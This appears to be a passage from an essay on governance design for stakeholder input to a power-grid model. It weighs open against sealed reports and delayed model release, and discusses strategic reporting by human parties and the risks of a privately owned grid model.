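| Access rule | Benefit | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Open queries, public reports | Everyone can look for errors in the model and in one another's claims | Stakeholders can tailor their reports to the others' |
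| Open queries, sealed reports | Stakeholders can learn what each cap would mean for them without seeing the others' reports | Nobody can challenge a rival's claims before the deadline, and the model still gives clues about them |
| Reports first, model released later | Stakeholders cannot use the model to plan their reports | They report without knowing what the caps would do, and outsiders find errors late |

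Delayed release can produce honest answers to a question that people don't yet understand, even though it sounds like the safest option. The association might ask for 4 hours and then learn from the model that a 3-hour cap would add only £2 to each household's annual bill. If the organisers let the association revise its report, the other parties will want to revise theirs too, and can now use the model to do so. If the organisers refuse, the specification will contain a preference that the association no longer holds.

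Sealed reports avoid much of this problem. Stakeholders can still study the model before they answer, but they cannot wait to see one another's numbers. Sealing is useful even under the median rule, because strategyproofness compares a stakeholder's possible reports while holding the others' fixed, so it doesn't protect against a rival that sees a report and retaliates. If reports were public, the operator could threaten to oppose the trust in a later negotiation unless the trust asked for a laxer cap.

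Even with sealing, the trust can use modelled household bills to predict the association's ranking. The organisers could let each stakeholder query only the effects on itself, while independent auditors see the whole model. The trust would then have to guess more, but it could not check whether the parts of the model that concern the operator omit a hazard. Another reason to restrict some queries is that an open model of a real grid could show an attacker which failures would black out a hospital.

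The worst arrangement may be one in which the operator or its contractor owns the grid model, and this could happen without anyone deliberately choosing it. In its 2024 thesis, ARIA wanted the modelling languages and tools to be public and open source by default, but allowed teams that built models for particular industries to keep them as private property. With a privately owned model, the operator could test thousands of reports to plan its own, while the trust and the association saw only the final certificate. The operator's rivals could not use the model to check its reports.
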